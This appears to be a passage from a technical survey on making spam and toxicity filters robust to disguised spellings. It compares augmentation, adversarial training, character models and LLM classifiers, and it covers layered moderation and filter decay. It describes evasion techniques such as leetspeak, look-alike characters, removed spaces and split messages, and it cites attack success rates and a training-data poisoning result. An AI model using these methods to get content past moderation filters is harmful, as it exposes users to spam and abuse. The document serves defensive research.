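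CERT-ED counts an emoji that replaces a word as one edit and "clock app" as two, so its guarantee can cover them in a long email with many other clues, but not in a short message whose label depends on the disguised word. When the system deletes 90% of words, 73% of the copies of "claim your prize" contain no words at all. Lowering the deletion rate $p$ doesn't help. If only "prize" marks the message as spam, a share $1-p$ of the copies keeps it, and the guaranteed share after one edit is $(1-p) - 1 + p = 0$.

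Such a proof should not succeed either, because replacing "prize" with "refund" is also one edit and may make the message harmless. RS-Del gives the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier with a one-word guarantee on the first sentence must give all three the same label, so it gets at least one of the other two wrong.

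A certificate also applies to whatever label the classifier gives, right or wrong. If a classifier doesn't recognize a code word, it may label the message harmless, and the certificate then guarantees that small edits won't change that label.

The guarantees don't cover a message split across several texts, because each proof concerns a single text. If someone sends "claim", "your" and "prize" separately, the filter receives three texts, each at least 11 deletions away from "claim your prize". A filter could join recent messages before classifying them, and a guarantee would then apply to the joined text, but none of these papers tested that.

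## Training on altered text and reading characters directly

Guarantees reduce accuracy on ordinary text and cover only the changes specified in advance. Most operators instead use simpler measures without guarantees, such as training the classifier on misspelled messages or choosing a model that reads individual letters, so that a misspelling destroys less of the word.

### Adding misspelled copies to the training data

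Noise augmentation adds randomly misspelled messages to the training data and keeps their original labels. It takes four steps:

1. Choose the kinds of change, preferably from misspellings in the service's own messages.
2. Choose what share of messages to alter, and how many words in each.
3. Alter toxic and harmless messages at the same rate.
4. Train on the mixture, then test on clean and altered messages that the classifier has not seen.

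The third step keeps the classifier from flagging harmless comments that contain typos. If only the toxic training messages contain misspellings, the classifier can learn to treat misspellings as a sign of toxicity.

There is no standard rate for misspelling training data. Sperduti and Moreo cite Karpukhin and colleagues (2019), who misspelled 40% of the training examples for translation systems. Other researchers add one altered copy of every message, so half of the training data is misspelled. Both rates are shares of examples, whereas Lees and colleagues altered 30% of letters when they retrained Perspective's model, a far heavier alteration.

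The program can also make new misspellings during training. If it alters a message 40% of the time, then over ten passes through the data the classifier trains on the clean message about six times and on up to four different misspellings of it. A stored copy would repeat the same misspelling ten times. The clean versions matter because training on typos can reduce accuracy on ordinary text, as it did by three points for BERT in Jones and colleagues' tests. A sensible approach is to try several alteration rates and keep the one that catches the most altered messages without raising the false positive rate on clean ones above a preset limit.

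The main danger of training on altered text is that the classifier learns only the changes its trainer thought of. Heigold and colleagues (2018) trained separate models on clean text, scrambled words, swapped letters and replaced letters. Every model did noticeably worse on kinds of misspelling that were missing from its training data. Sperduti and Moreo add that no training set can cover all possible character combinations, that spellings change over time, and that augmentation usually makes some misspellings much more common in training than in real messages.

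A tester can measure how well a classifier handles unfamiliar alterations by leaving one kind out of training, for example by training on deleted and swapped letters and testing on inserted full stops. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* compares training on plain text, disguised text and both together, and tests on each of the three. The results on plain text show how much the extra training reduced performance there.

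A classifier that still fails on misspellings may have seen too few of them or may be unable to learn them. Nelson Liu and colleagues (2019) devised a check called inoculation by fine-tuning, which takes a model trained on ordinary data and trains it further on some of the difficult examples. If the model's score on difficult examples rises, more such data will probably help. In their tests on pairs of sentences, the models still struggled with misspellings after the extra training.

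### Training against a search program

Adversarial training replaces the random misspellings with ones that fool the classifier. The trainer runs a program that searches for misspellings the current classifier gets wrong, adds the misspelled texts to the training data with their correct labels, and trains again. The trainer repeats these steps until accuracy under attack stops rising.

This takes much more computing. Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024), in *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, ran a typo search against five sentiment classifiers, and it needed an average of 339 to 381 queries per review. At that rate, one round on 100,000 training messages would take about 36 million runs of the classifier. Some researchers avoid the search by shifting the numbers that represent the text inside the model in the direction that most increases its error. The model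 then learns to resist small shifts in those numbers, which may not match the shifts that real misspellings cause.

Adversarial training has given disappointing results against misspellings. It hardly helped in Pruthi and colleagues' film review test. In Huang, Stanforth and colleagues' test, it protected well against HotFlip but gave little protection against a search of every permitted typo.

Ahmed and colleagues had more success with Bangla sentiment classifiers, though their attacks replaced words or rewrote sentences. They trained classifiers on paraphrases, on sentences translated into English and back, or on altered text from all their attacks. Training on the combined set lowered the success rate of every attack. They tested the same families of attack that they had used in training, so the result supports training on many kinds of change but doesn't show that the classifiers would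 resist a new kind. MuRIL, a model trained on many Indian languages, was markedly more robust than the models built specifically for Bangla.

### Seven hate-speech classifiers in 2018

Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier papers before they re-tested Perspective. Two took runs of one to five characters as input, and five took whole words. The researchers altered the hateful comments in each test set and tested the classifiers. They then doubled the training data by adding altered copies of both hateful and ordinary comments, and tested again.

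The table shows F1 on the hateful class for two of the seven models. The character model is a logistic regression that scored 0.75 on clean comments, and the word model is an LSTM that scored 0.70.

| Alteration | Character model | After training | Word model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Leetspeak | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| A space inside each word | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
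| All spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common words added at the end | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The typos swapped two inner letters of a word. An automatic spelling corrector raised the scores on them to 0.68 for the character model and 0.67 for the word model. The corrector worked about as well as training on altered text for the word model and slightly worse for the character model.

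Training worked best on leetspeak because the program always replaced a given letter with the same digit. If the rule turns "i" into "1" and "e" into "3", "prize" becomes "pr1z3" every time, and a word model needs to learn only one extra string. By contrast, "stupid" has six possible swaps of two inner letters and five places for a space, so a misspelling in the test set may never have appeared in training. Because the leetspeak replacements are fixed, a simple conversion table could also reverse them without any training. Typing "pr!ze" would defeat both the table and the trained word model unless someone had included "!" as a replacement for "i".

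Removing the spaces turns a comment into one long unknown word. Training on "claimyourprize" adds that string to a word model's vocabulary, which helps only if somebody posts exactly the same comment again. None of the five word models scored above 0.02 on such text, even after training on it. The character models could still use the letter sequences within each word, and after the same training they returned to their scores on unaltered comments. Gröndahl and colleagues also deleted every space from the character models' training and test comments. This lowered their scores by at most 0.03 and meant that adding or removing spaces no longer had any effect.

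The character model's advantage may be smaller than the table suggests, because it was trained on Wikipedia comments and the LSTM on tweets. The data can matter a great deal. When Gröndahl and colleagues added common words to the end of comments, the F1 of one type of neural network fell from 0.76 to 0.64 with one set of tweets and from 0.69 to 0.18 with another. They left the ordinary comments in the test sets unaltered, so the experiment can't show whether training on altered text made the classifiers flag harmless misspellings. They also don't report how the retrained classifiers scored on clean comments. The word models predate BERT, and a current model would split an unknown word into pieces instead of discarding it.

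Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, tested similar changes on Perspective and on HateSonar, an open-source classifier based on logistic regression. Their best attack got 86.8% of hateful tweets past detection. Their "leetspeak" mostly swaps letters for look-alikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "a", so training a classifier on Gröndahl and colleagues' digits would not cover these swaps. Perspective sometimes returned no score for heavily altered tweets, and one of their measures counts these as evasions, although a site could send such comments to a moderator. The paper appeared in 2025 but refers to crimes committed in 2018 as "last year", so they probably tested the 2019 version of Perspective.

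### Models that read characters or bytes

Gröndahl and colleagues' character models only counted runs of letters. Later models combine character input with a transformer like BERT. Character input requires more computation than word input because a transformer compares each position in a text with every other position. The work grows roughly with the square of the length. A comment of 20 words and 120 characters has 400 pairs of positions if each word is one unit and 14,400 if each character is.

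Four models from 2020 and 2021 deal with this in different ways. The table uses the same 120-character comment and ignores punctuation.

| Model | What it reads | How it shortens the text | Positions in the main network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterBERT | the characters of each word | turns each word into one unit | 20 |
| CANINE | Unicode characters | merges every four positions into one | 30 |
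| Charformer | UTF-8 bytes | blends neighbouring bytes, then merges every two or three positions | 40 to 60 |
| ByT5 | UTF-8 bytes | does not shorten it | 120 |

CharacterBERT replaces BERT's table of word pieces with a small network that reads the letters of a word and produces one vector for the whole word. "Prixe" therefore gets its own vector, which can be close to that of "prize". But CharacterBERT still splits text at spaces and punctuation, so it reads "p.r.i.z.e" as nine separate one-character words.

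CANINE has no fixed vocabulary. It computes a representation from each character's Unicode number, so it can accept any character in any script. Its first layer compares each character only with those nearby, and the model then merges the positions in groups of four before the layers that need the most computation.

Charformer learns how to group the bytes. At each position it scores blocks of different lengths and blends them according to the scores. The scoring network trains with the rest of the model, so it can learn groupings that suit the task. Perspective's 2022 model is a Charformer.

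ByT5 is a version of Google's multilingual model mT5 that reads bytes instead of word pieces. It needs no large table of word pieces and has more encoder layers, but it is slow on long inputs because it has to process every byte.

In tests by their own developers, CharacterBERT and ByT5 lost less accuracy on artificially misspelled text than the word-piece models they were based on. The difference was especially large for ByT5 when the text had random capitals. Charformer did best in Lees and colleagues' test of replaced letters.

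Tests in Korean gave similar results. Korean writing combines letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks. *KOMBO* (2026) added random typos to pairs of sentences, at rates from 0% to 40% in five-point steps, and asked models whether one sentence followed from the other. Models that read large units were highly vulnerable to the typos, while the performance of those that read syllables or jamo declined gradually.

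Despite these results, word pieces remain the usual choice. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) notes that byte-level models consistently struggle to match word-piece models in training efficiency and performance on later tasks. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps an ordinary tokeniser but builds the representation of each piece from its bytes, so that pieces with similar spellings start out with similar representations. Adding one typo to a prompt changed the next word predicted by a small model of this kind less often than it did for an ordinary model. The test had only 110 pairs of prompts, and the typos still broke words into extra pieces in both models.

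### Random typos and chosen ones

Character models look much less robust when a program searches for misspellings that cause errors, as in the attacks on CANINE and on Pruthi and colleagues' character-only network. Each spelling that these models distinguish gives the program another input that might change the prediction.

In *Analyzing Adversarial Strategies and Countermeasures for Cyberbullying Detection*, Juarez, Abdukhamidov and colleagues compared classifiers that counted words with versions of the same classifiers that counted runs of characters. Their program replaced letters in the most influential words with look-alikes until the label changed. It succeeded on 35% of tweets against the character version of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and on 19% against the word version. For a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, the figures were 28% and 18%. Other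 classifiers were equally easy to fool with either input or harder to fool with characters, so neither kind of input was safer overall.

CyberBERT, a word-piece model, looked much safer, with attack success rates of 10% on tweets and 8% on comments from the video service Vine. However, Juarez and colleagues treated the attack as inapplicable to CyberBERT on Instagram comments and to an LSTM on all three datasets, because the altered words fell outside the models' vocabularies. An evader would count those cases as successes, because the classifier can no longer use the altered word. Juarez and colleagues also credit adversarial training with improving robustness but give no figures.

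### Large language models as classifiers

Large language models are trained on web pages that contain many ordinary misspellings, and they can use the rest of a message to work out a damaged word. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) tested whether larger models handle typos better. They collected real typos from Wikipedia's edit history by finding corrections that changed one character, including 9,370 in English. They trained nine models on clean text and replaced up to four words in each test text with these typos.

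The table shows the English results on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The last column is the relative loss that *TokSuite* uses.

| Model | Parameters | Clean | Misspelled | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.18 billion | 82.6% | 71.9% | 12.9% |
| XLM-R | 0.28 billion | 84.8% | 75.2% | 11.3% |
| mT5 | 0.3 billion | 73.9% | 65.8% | 10.9% |
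| mT5 | 0.58 billion | 84.5% | 74.3% | 12.1% |
| mT5 | 1 billion | 88.8% | 80.4% | 9.5% |
| mT5 | 3 billion | 90.1% | 83.1% | 7.8% |
| BLOOM | 7 billion | 89.5% | 82.5% | 7.9% |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 90.7% | 84.6% | 6.7% |
| mT5 | 13 billion | 91.3% | 86.0% | 5.8% |

Size clearly helped on this task, although even the largest model lost five points. The pattern is weaker across all three tasks and six languages. The largest mT5 lost the least on average (2.27 points), but the smallest had the second-smallest loss (2.47), even though Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues describe it as the most vulnerable mT5. The smallest model had the lowest clean scores on the sentence task, so its scores had less room to fall. Falcon and BLOOM lost more on average than the much smaller mBERT, mainly because they did badly at finding names in misspelled text. Every model lost less than one point on sorting spoken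 commands into seven types.

Newer models were also more robust in Bangla. Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Text*, compared two older models, BanglaBERT and XLM-R, with Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models of one to eight billion parameters. The models had to find the word in a news sentence that signals an event, such as an election or a flood, and classify the event as one of 40 types. A program misspelled 10% to 40% of the words using rules based on how people type Bangla, including rules for errors in joined consonants.

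The smaller models did better on clean text but degraded substantially on noisy text. The language models held up much better, particularly when the word that signalled the event was misspelled, and larger language models were more robust than smaller ones. That case is similar to a disguised insult, where the altered word provides most of the evidence. Training on clean and noisy text together narrowed the gap, because it helped BanglaBERT and XLM-R most. The noisy training text came from automatic transcripts of television news, whose errors come from mishearing rather than typing. The language models also required a lot of computation, since Sijan and colleagues ran each one 40 times per sentence, once for each type of event.

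*Evaluation of Hate Speech Detection Using Large Language Models and Geographical Contextualization* (Hossain, 2025) reports that Llama 2 misclassified 62.5% of manipulated samples in a hate speech test. Hossain describes the samples as adversarially generated, which can mean reworded as well as misspelled, so it is hard to tell how much of the error came from misspelling. Vitorino and colleagues' typo search made the classifiers mislabel 50% to 90% of film reviews, depending on the model. The classifiers they call large language models were BERT and four models of similar type. Every success rate they report is a multiple of ten and they don't state the sample size, so they may have tested as few as ten reviews per model.

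More capable models seem to have narrowed the gap for ordinary misspellings. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites earlier comparisons in which GPT-4 approached human resilience, and GPT-4o-mini still flagged most statements with five misspelled words in Fillies and colleagues' algospeak experiment. None of these results involved a program searching for spellings that fool the model, and Llama 2-Chat failed badly when Charmer ran such a search. An operator choosing between a small classifier trained on misspelled text and a current language model would need both tested on the same disguised messages, at the same false positive rate and with the same number of queries, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

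## Running a filter while spellings keep changing

A filter needs several defences because none can handle every disguise. The first should be text clean-up, which takes little computing and can reverse many changes, such as extra spaces and look-alike characters, before any model runs. Some commercial products seem to lack this step. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent spam to their own phones and counted how much three filtering apps caught. The apps caught 79% to 90% of ordinary spam, 47% to 55% of spam with extra spaces, and 40% to 43% of spam with look-alike characters.

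### Layers and their costs

| Layer | Delay and computing | Typical wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up and word lists | almost none | "scan", which is one letter from "scam" |
| Small trained classifier | one run of a small model per message | friendly messages with words like "free" or "offer" |
| Large language model, for doubtful messages | far more computing and a longer wait | harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones |
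| People, for appeals | minutes to days, plus wages | borderline messages on which people disagree |

The delay figures are rough estimates, because studies of misspellings rarely measure delays. The computing saved by using the large model selectively is easier to estimate. If the large model needs 100 times as much computing as the small classifier, running both on every message takes 101 times as much as running the small classifier alone. Running the large model on only 5% of messages reduces the average to 6 times as much.

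The usual rule of forwarding messages that score near the threshold for a second check misses many disguised messages, because a misspelling can push the score far below the threshold. The toy spam filter from the first section gave "claim your prixe" 0.23, so a rule that forwarded scores between 0.4 and 0.6 would deliver it unchecked. The system should also forward a message if clean-up changed a word in it, if an unknown word resembles a listed one, or if the filter has just blocked the same sender. An approximate match should only lead to forwarding, since blocking on it would also block harmless messages such as "please scan the form".

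The large model will make mistakes too. Kaushik and Hasan tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on 2,000 Roblox conversations labelled by people. It found 71% of the unsafe ones, but only 31% of the conversations it flagged were unsafe. A model with that error rate can select conversations for human review, but it shouldn't penalize users by itself.

Only a small site can have people check everything. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, studied a German newspaper whose staff reviewed each comment before publication, about 420 a day in their data. Larger sites have to reserve human review for appeals and a sample of other decisions.

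Some operators run several classifiers together. Salman and colleagues trained seven and counted a message as spam if even a minority flagged it.

| Detector | Harmless messages flagged | Ordinary spam missed | Look-alike spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, minority vote | 2.86% | 0.40% | 83.4% |
| Seven models, minority vote | 11.36% | 0.21% | 85.0% |
| One BERT model trained on every alteration tested | 0.82% | 1.34% | 99.5% |

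Adding four models to a single model quadrupled the false positives and caught hardly any more disguised spam. The single model did best on look-alike letters because its training included them. Combining models helped more with changes missing from a model's training. A BERT model trained only on inserted and invisible characters caught 79.7% of look-alike spam, and adding two other models raised this to 88.6%. A table converting look-alike letters to ordinary ones might have closed the gap with less computation.

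Salman and colleagues recommend different settings for different traffic. Blocking a login code can lock somebody out of a bank account, so on channels that carry these codes they suggest requiring most or all of the models to agree before flagging a message. That would reduce wrong flags, but a majority vote of the three models caught only 45.4% of look-alike spam. Channels full of advertising can tolerate more wrong flags.

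### Why filters decay

A filter can get worse even if its code stays the same. Justen and colleagues distinguish changes in what people write from changes in what moderators consider abusive. A new topic brings words that were not in the classifier's training data, while a new rule makes some of its training labels wrong.

Spammers are a third cause, because they react to the filter. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a 2004 paper, describes a perpetual arms race in which each new filtering technique works only until spammers find a way around it. It warns that researchers usually treat their data as if it did not change in response to the filter.

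In *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*, Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues (2026) describe the same cycle on social media, in videos that promote eating disorders. A platform bans a term, users respell it, and the platform bans the new spelling. Users then adopt an ordinary word that the platform can't ban without blocking harmless posts. Shaveet and colleagues add that published lists of terms are usually out of date because academic studies can take more than one or two years to appear. They propose a dataset that would be continually updated by clinicians and people with recent experience of such videos.

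Telling users exactly which word caused a block speeds up this cycle of respelling and blocking, as on Roblox. Hiding the reason slows it down but leaves innocent writers unable to correct a misunderstanding. A reasonable compromise is to name the rule and offer an appeal without highlighting the word.

### Testing on later messages

Most studies divide their messages at random into training and test sets, so both sets cover the same dates. A filter in use always classifies messages written after its training data. A date-split test reproduces this by training on earlier messages and testing on later ones.

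Justen and colleagues ran such a test on 256,173 comments posted between November 2018 and June 2020. They built two training sets of equal size, one from the first year only and one from the whole period, and trained a classifier on each. They tested both on comments from the last eight months that were in neither training set. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Test month | Trained on the first year | Trained on the whole period |
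|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 |
| All eight months | 0.590 | 0.632 |

The gap between the classifiers grew from about 0.04 to 0.10. In a second experiment with four-month blocks, F1 dropped by up to 0.31 in tests on later blocks but only slightly in tests on earlier ones.

This is good evidence of decay but poor evidence about spelling, because the new words were mostly about the pandemic, such as "corona" and "lockdown", and the classifiers used only the 3,000 most common words and word pairs. Justen and colleagues also report an Italian study by Florio and colleagues (2020), in which a BERT model's F1 score fell by 0.227 over six months of tweets, so reading word pieces doesn't prevent decay. *HALTT* (2026), which covers more than a century of hateful vocabulary, cites further work with similar results. *Hatevolution*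 (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on changing hate speech and found that results on fixed benchmarks didn't match results on time-sensitive tests.

Finding out whether a model's performance falls over time requires testing the same model on several later periods. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) points out that comparing old and new training data on a single test period shows only whether retraining helps.

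There appears to be no published study that trained a filter on earlier disguised spellings and tested it on later ones. Salman and colleagues' BERT model caught 910 of 913 scam messages from a 2024 collection, but its own training data also ran to 2024. An operator with dated logs could run the missing test:

1. Record when each disguised spelling first appeared.
2. Train on the spellings that appeared before a cutoff date.
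3. Put older and newer spellings into the same messages, so that a change of topic can't explain the difference.
4. Measure recall separately for the spellings from each later month, at a fixed threshold.
5. Measure false positives on harmless messages from the same months.
6. Repeat with other cutoff dates.

The logs contain only disguises that somebody noticed, so the result will probably understate the decay in recall. It can still show how often to retrain. If recall falls below the operator's limit after three months, retraining every six months is too slow.

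Justen and colleagues suggest retraining regularly on recent messages and discarding old ones, which still requires people to label some new messages. Discarding old spellings is riskier, because users can return to them once the filter stops recognising them. The operator can replace old messages but keep the list of spellings.

### What Kaushik and Hasan recommend for Roblox

Kaushik and Hasan recommend combining language models with approximate string matching and regularly updated lists of slang and code words. They expect matching to catch spelling variants faster than a language model would, with less computing and perhaps more accurately, leaving the language model to detect serious harms such as grooming. They didn't test this combination.

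They also recommend judging several messages together, because players split words and sentences across messages, but acknowledge that doing this continuously could be unsustainable with millions of users. If a model rereads the previous 49 messages whenever a new one arrives, it processes about 50 times as much text as it would reading each message once. A lightweight program could instead join the last few messages from one sender and check the result against a word list, which would catch "pri" followed by "ze" but not a gradual attempt at grooming.

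To limit the cost, they would closely monitor only players whose messages the filter keeps masking. A slower model with a longer window, and possibly human moderators, would review those players across all games. Game creators have asked Roblox for this kind of help because they find it hard to coordinate with one another.

The privacy objection is strongest when a platform tracks players across games, because it has to keep a record of their behaviour, and many of them are children. A wrong flag in one game would also bring closer scrutiny in the others. A platform can reduce the harm by deleting old flags, limiting who can read the record, and running models on its own machines, as Kaushik and Hasan did for their research.

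Training a filter on private text messages normally means uploading them. *SpamDam* (2024), a study of text-message spam, tested federated learning, in which each device trains on its own messages and sends back only changes to the model. Accuracy was between 98.3% and 98.7%, compared with 98.9% for ordinary training. This protects messages during training, but the filter still needs a record of repeat offenders.

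Their last recommendation is to make reporting easier and show users that it works. They suspect that seeing abusive messages masked while the sender carries on makes players distrust the system. But reports shouldn't go straight into the training data. In *SpamDam*'s experiments, when 1% of the spam examples were harmless messages with a chosen brand name inserted, the retrained filter flagged up to 54% of other harmless messages containing that name. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a routine test could miss the problem.

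In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues suggested the simpler measure of temporarily blocking a user after several failed attempts. This would slow anyone testing spellings one at a time. It would do less against people who copy a spelling that already works or open a new account, and it would also block innocent users whose messages the filter often misclassifies.

Suppose a site blocks anyone with three flagged messages in a day, and two harmless users each send 50 messages. If the filter wrongly flags 2% of the first user's messages, that user has about an 8% chance of being blocked. If it wrongly flags 6% of the second user's messages, perhaps because of dialect spellings, the chance is about 58%. Both figures assume that the errors are independent. After three flags, it is therefore safer to send a user's later messages to a slower model or a person than to block the user automatically.

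### People who break no rule

Each defence can put particular groups of harmless writers at a disadvantage.

Dialect speakers use consistent spellings, but a spelling corrector may change them and a classifier may treat them as a sign of abuse. Second-language writers and children make more accidental errors, some of which resemble a word on the filter's list.

People who reclaim a slur use it about themselves or among friends, and a word list can't distinguish this from an attack. Teaching the filter to recognise disguised spellings of the slur makes the problem worse unless the system also considers who is speaking and to whom. Discussions of health also share many words with harmful posts. Someone describing recovery from an eating disorder may name the same behaviours as someone promoting it, so banning those words blocks both.

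Accuracy can hide false positives when a test set is mostly spam. In *SpamDam*, a BERT filter scored 98.9% on such a set, but when the test also included many ordinary tweets, it wrongly flagged 70.8% of the harmless messages. Training the filter on other tweets cut that rate to 0.74%, but on the original test set the false positive rate fell only from 7.5% to 4.3%. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning what tweets look like, so it may not carry over to other harmless writing.

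To measure the harm, a tester needs real harmless messages from each group, labeled by people who know the dialect or community. The tester runs them through the whole system at the working threshold and compares the false positive rate with the rate for other users. The tester then adds ordinary misspellings to harmless messages and reruns them to see how many wrong flags come from the spelling alone. About 750 messages per group are enough to measure a rate near 2% to within one percentage point. If a test of only 100 messages produces no wrong flags, the true rate could still be almost 3%.

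Appeals are another way to find wrongly blocked messages, but they undercount them because many people don't appeal. Moderators should also review a random sample of blocked messages that nobody appealed.

### A checklist for judging a claim of robustness

- Does the claim say who alters the text, which changes they can make and how many attempts they get?
- Did the test include kinds of alteration that the filter had not trained on, and spellings that people have really used?
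- Do the altered messages survive the real channel? Salman and colleagues found that characters that reverse text direction fooled classifiers but did not survive delivery by text message.
- Did the attack target the whole system, including clean-up and spelling correction?
- Did people confirm that they could still read the altered messages and that the meaning had not changed?
- Does the team report recall before and during the attack, at the threshold it uses in practice?
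- What is the false positive rate at that threshold on ordinary messages, misspelled harmless messages and messages from the groups most at risk?
- Did the test messages come from several periods after the training data ended?
- Can somebody else repeat the test, with the exact texts, the model version and the dates?
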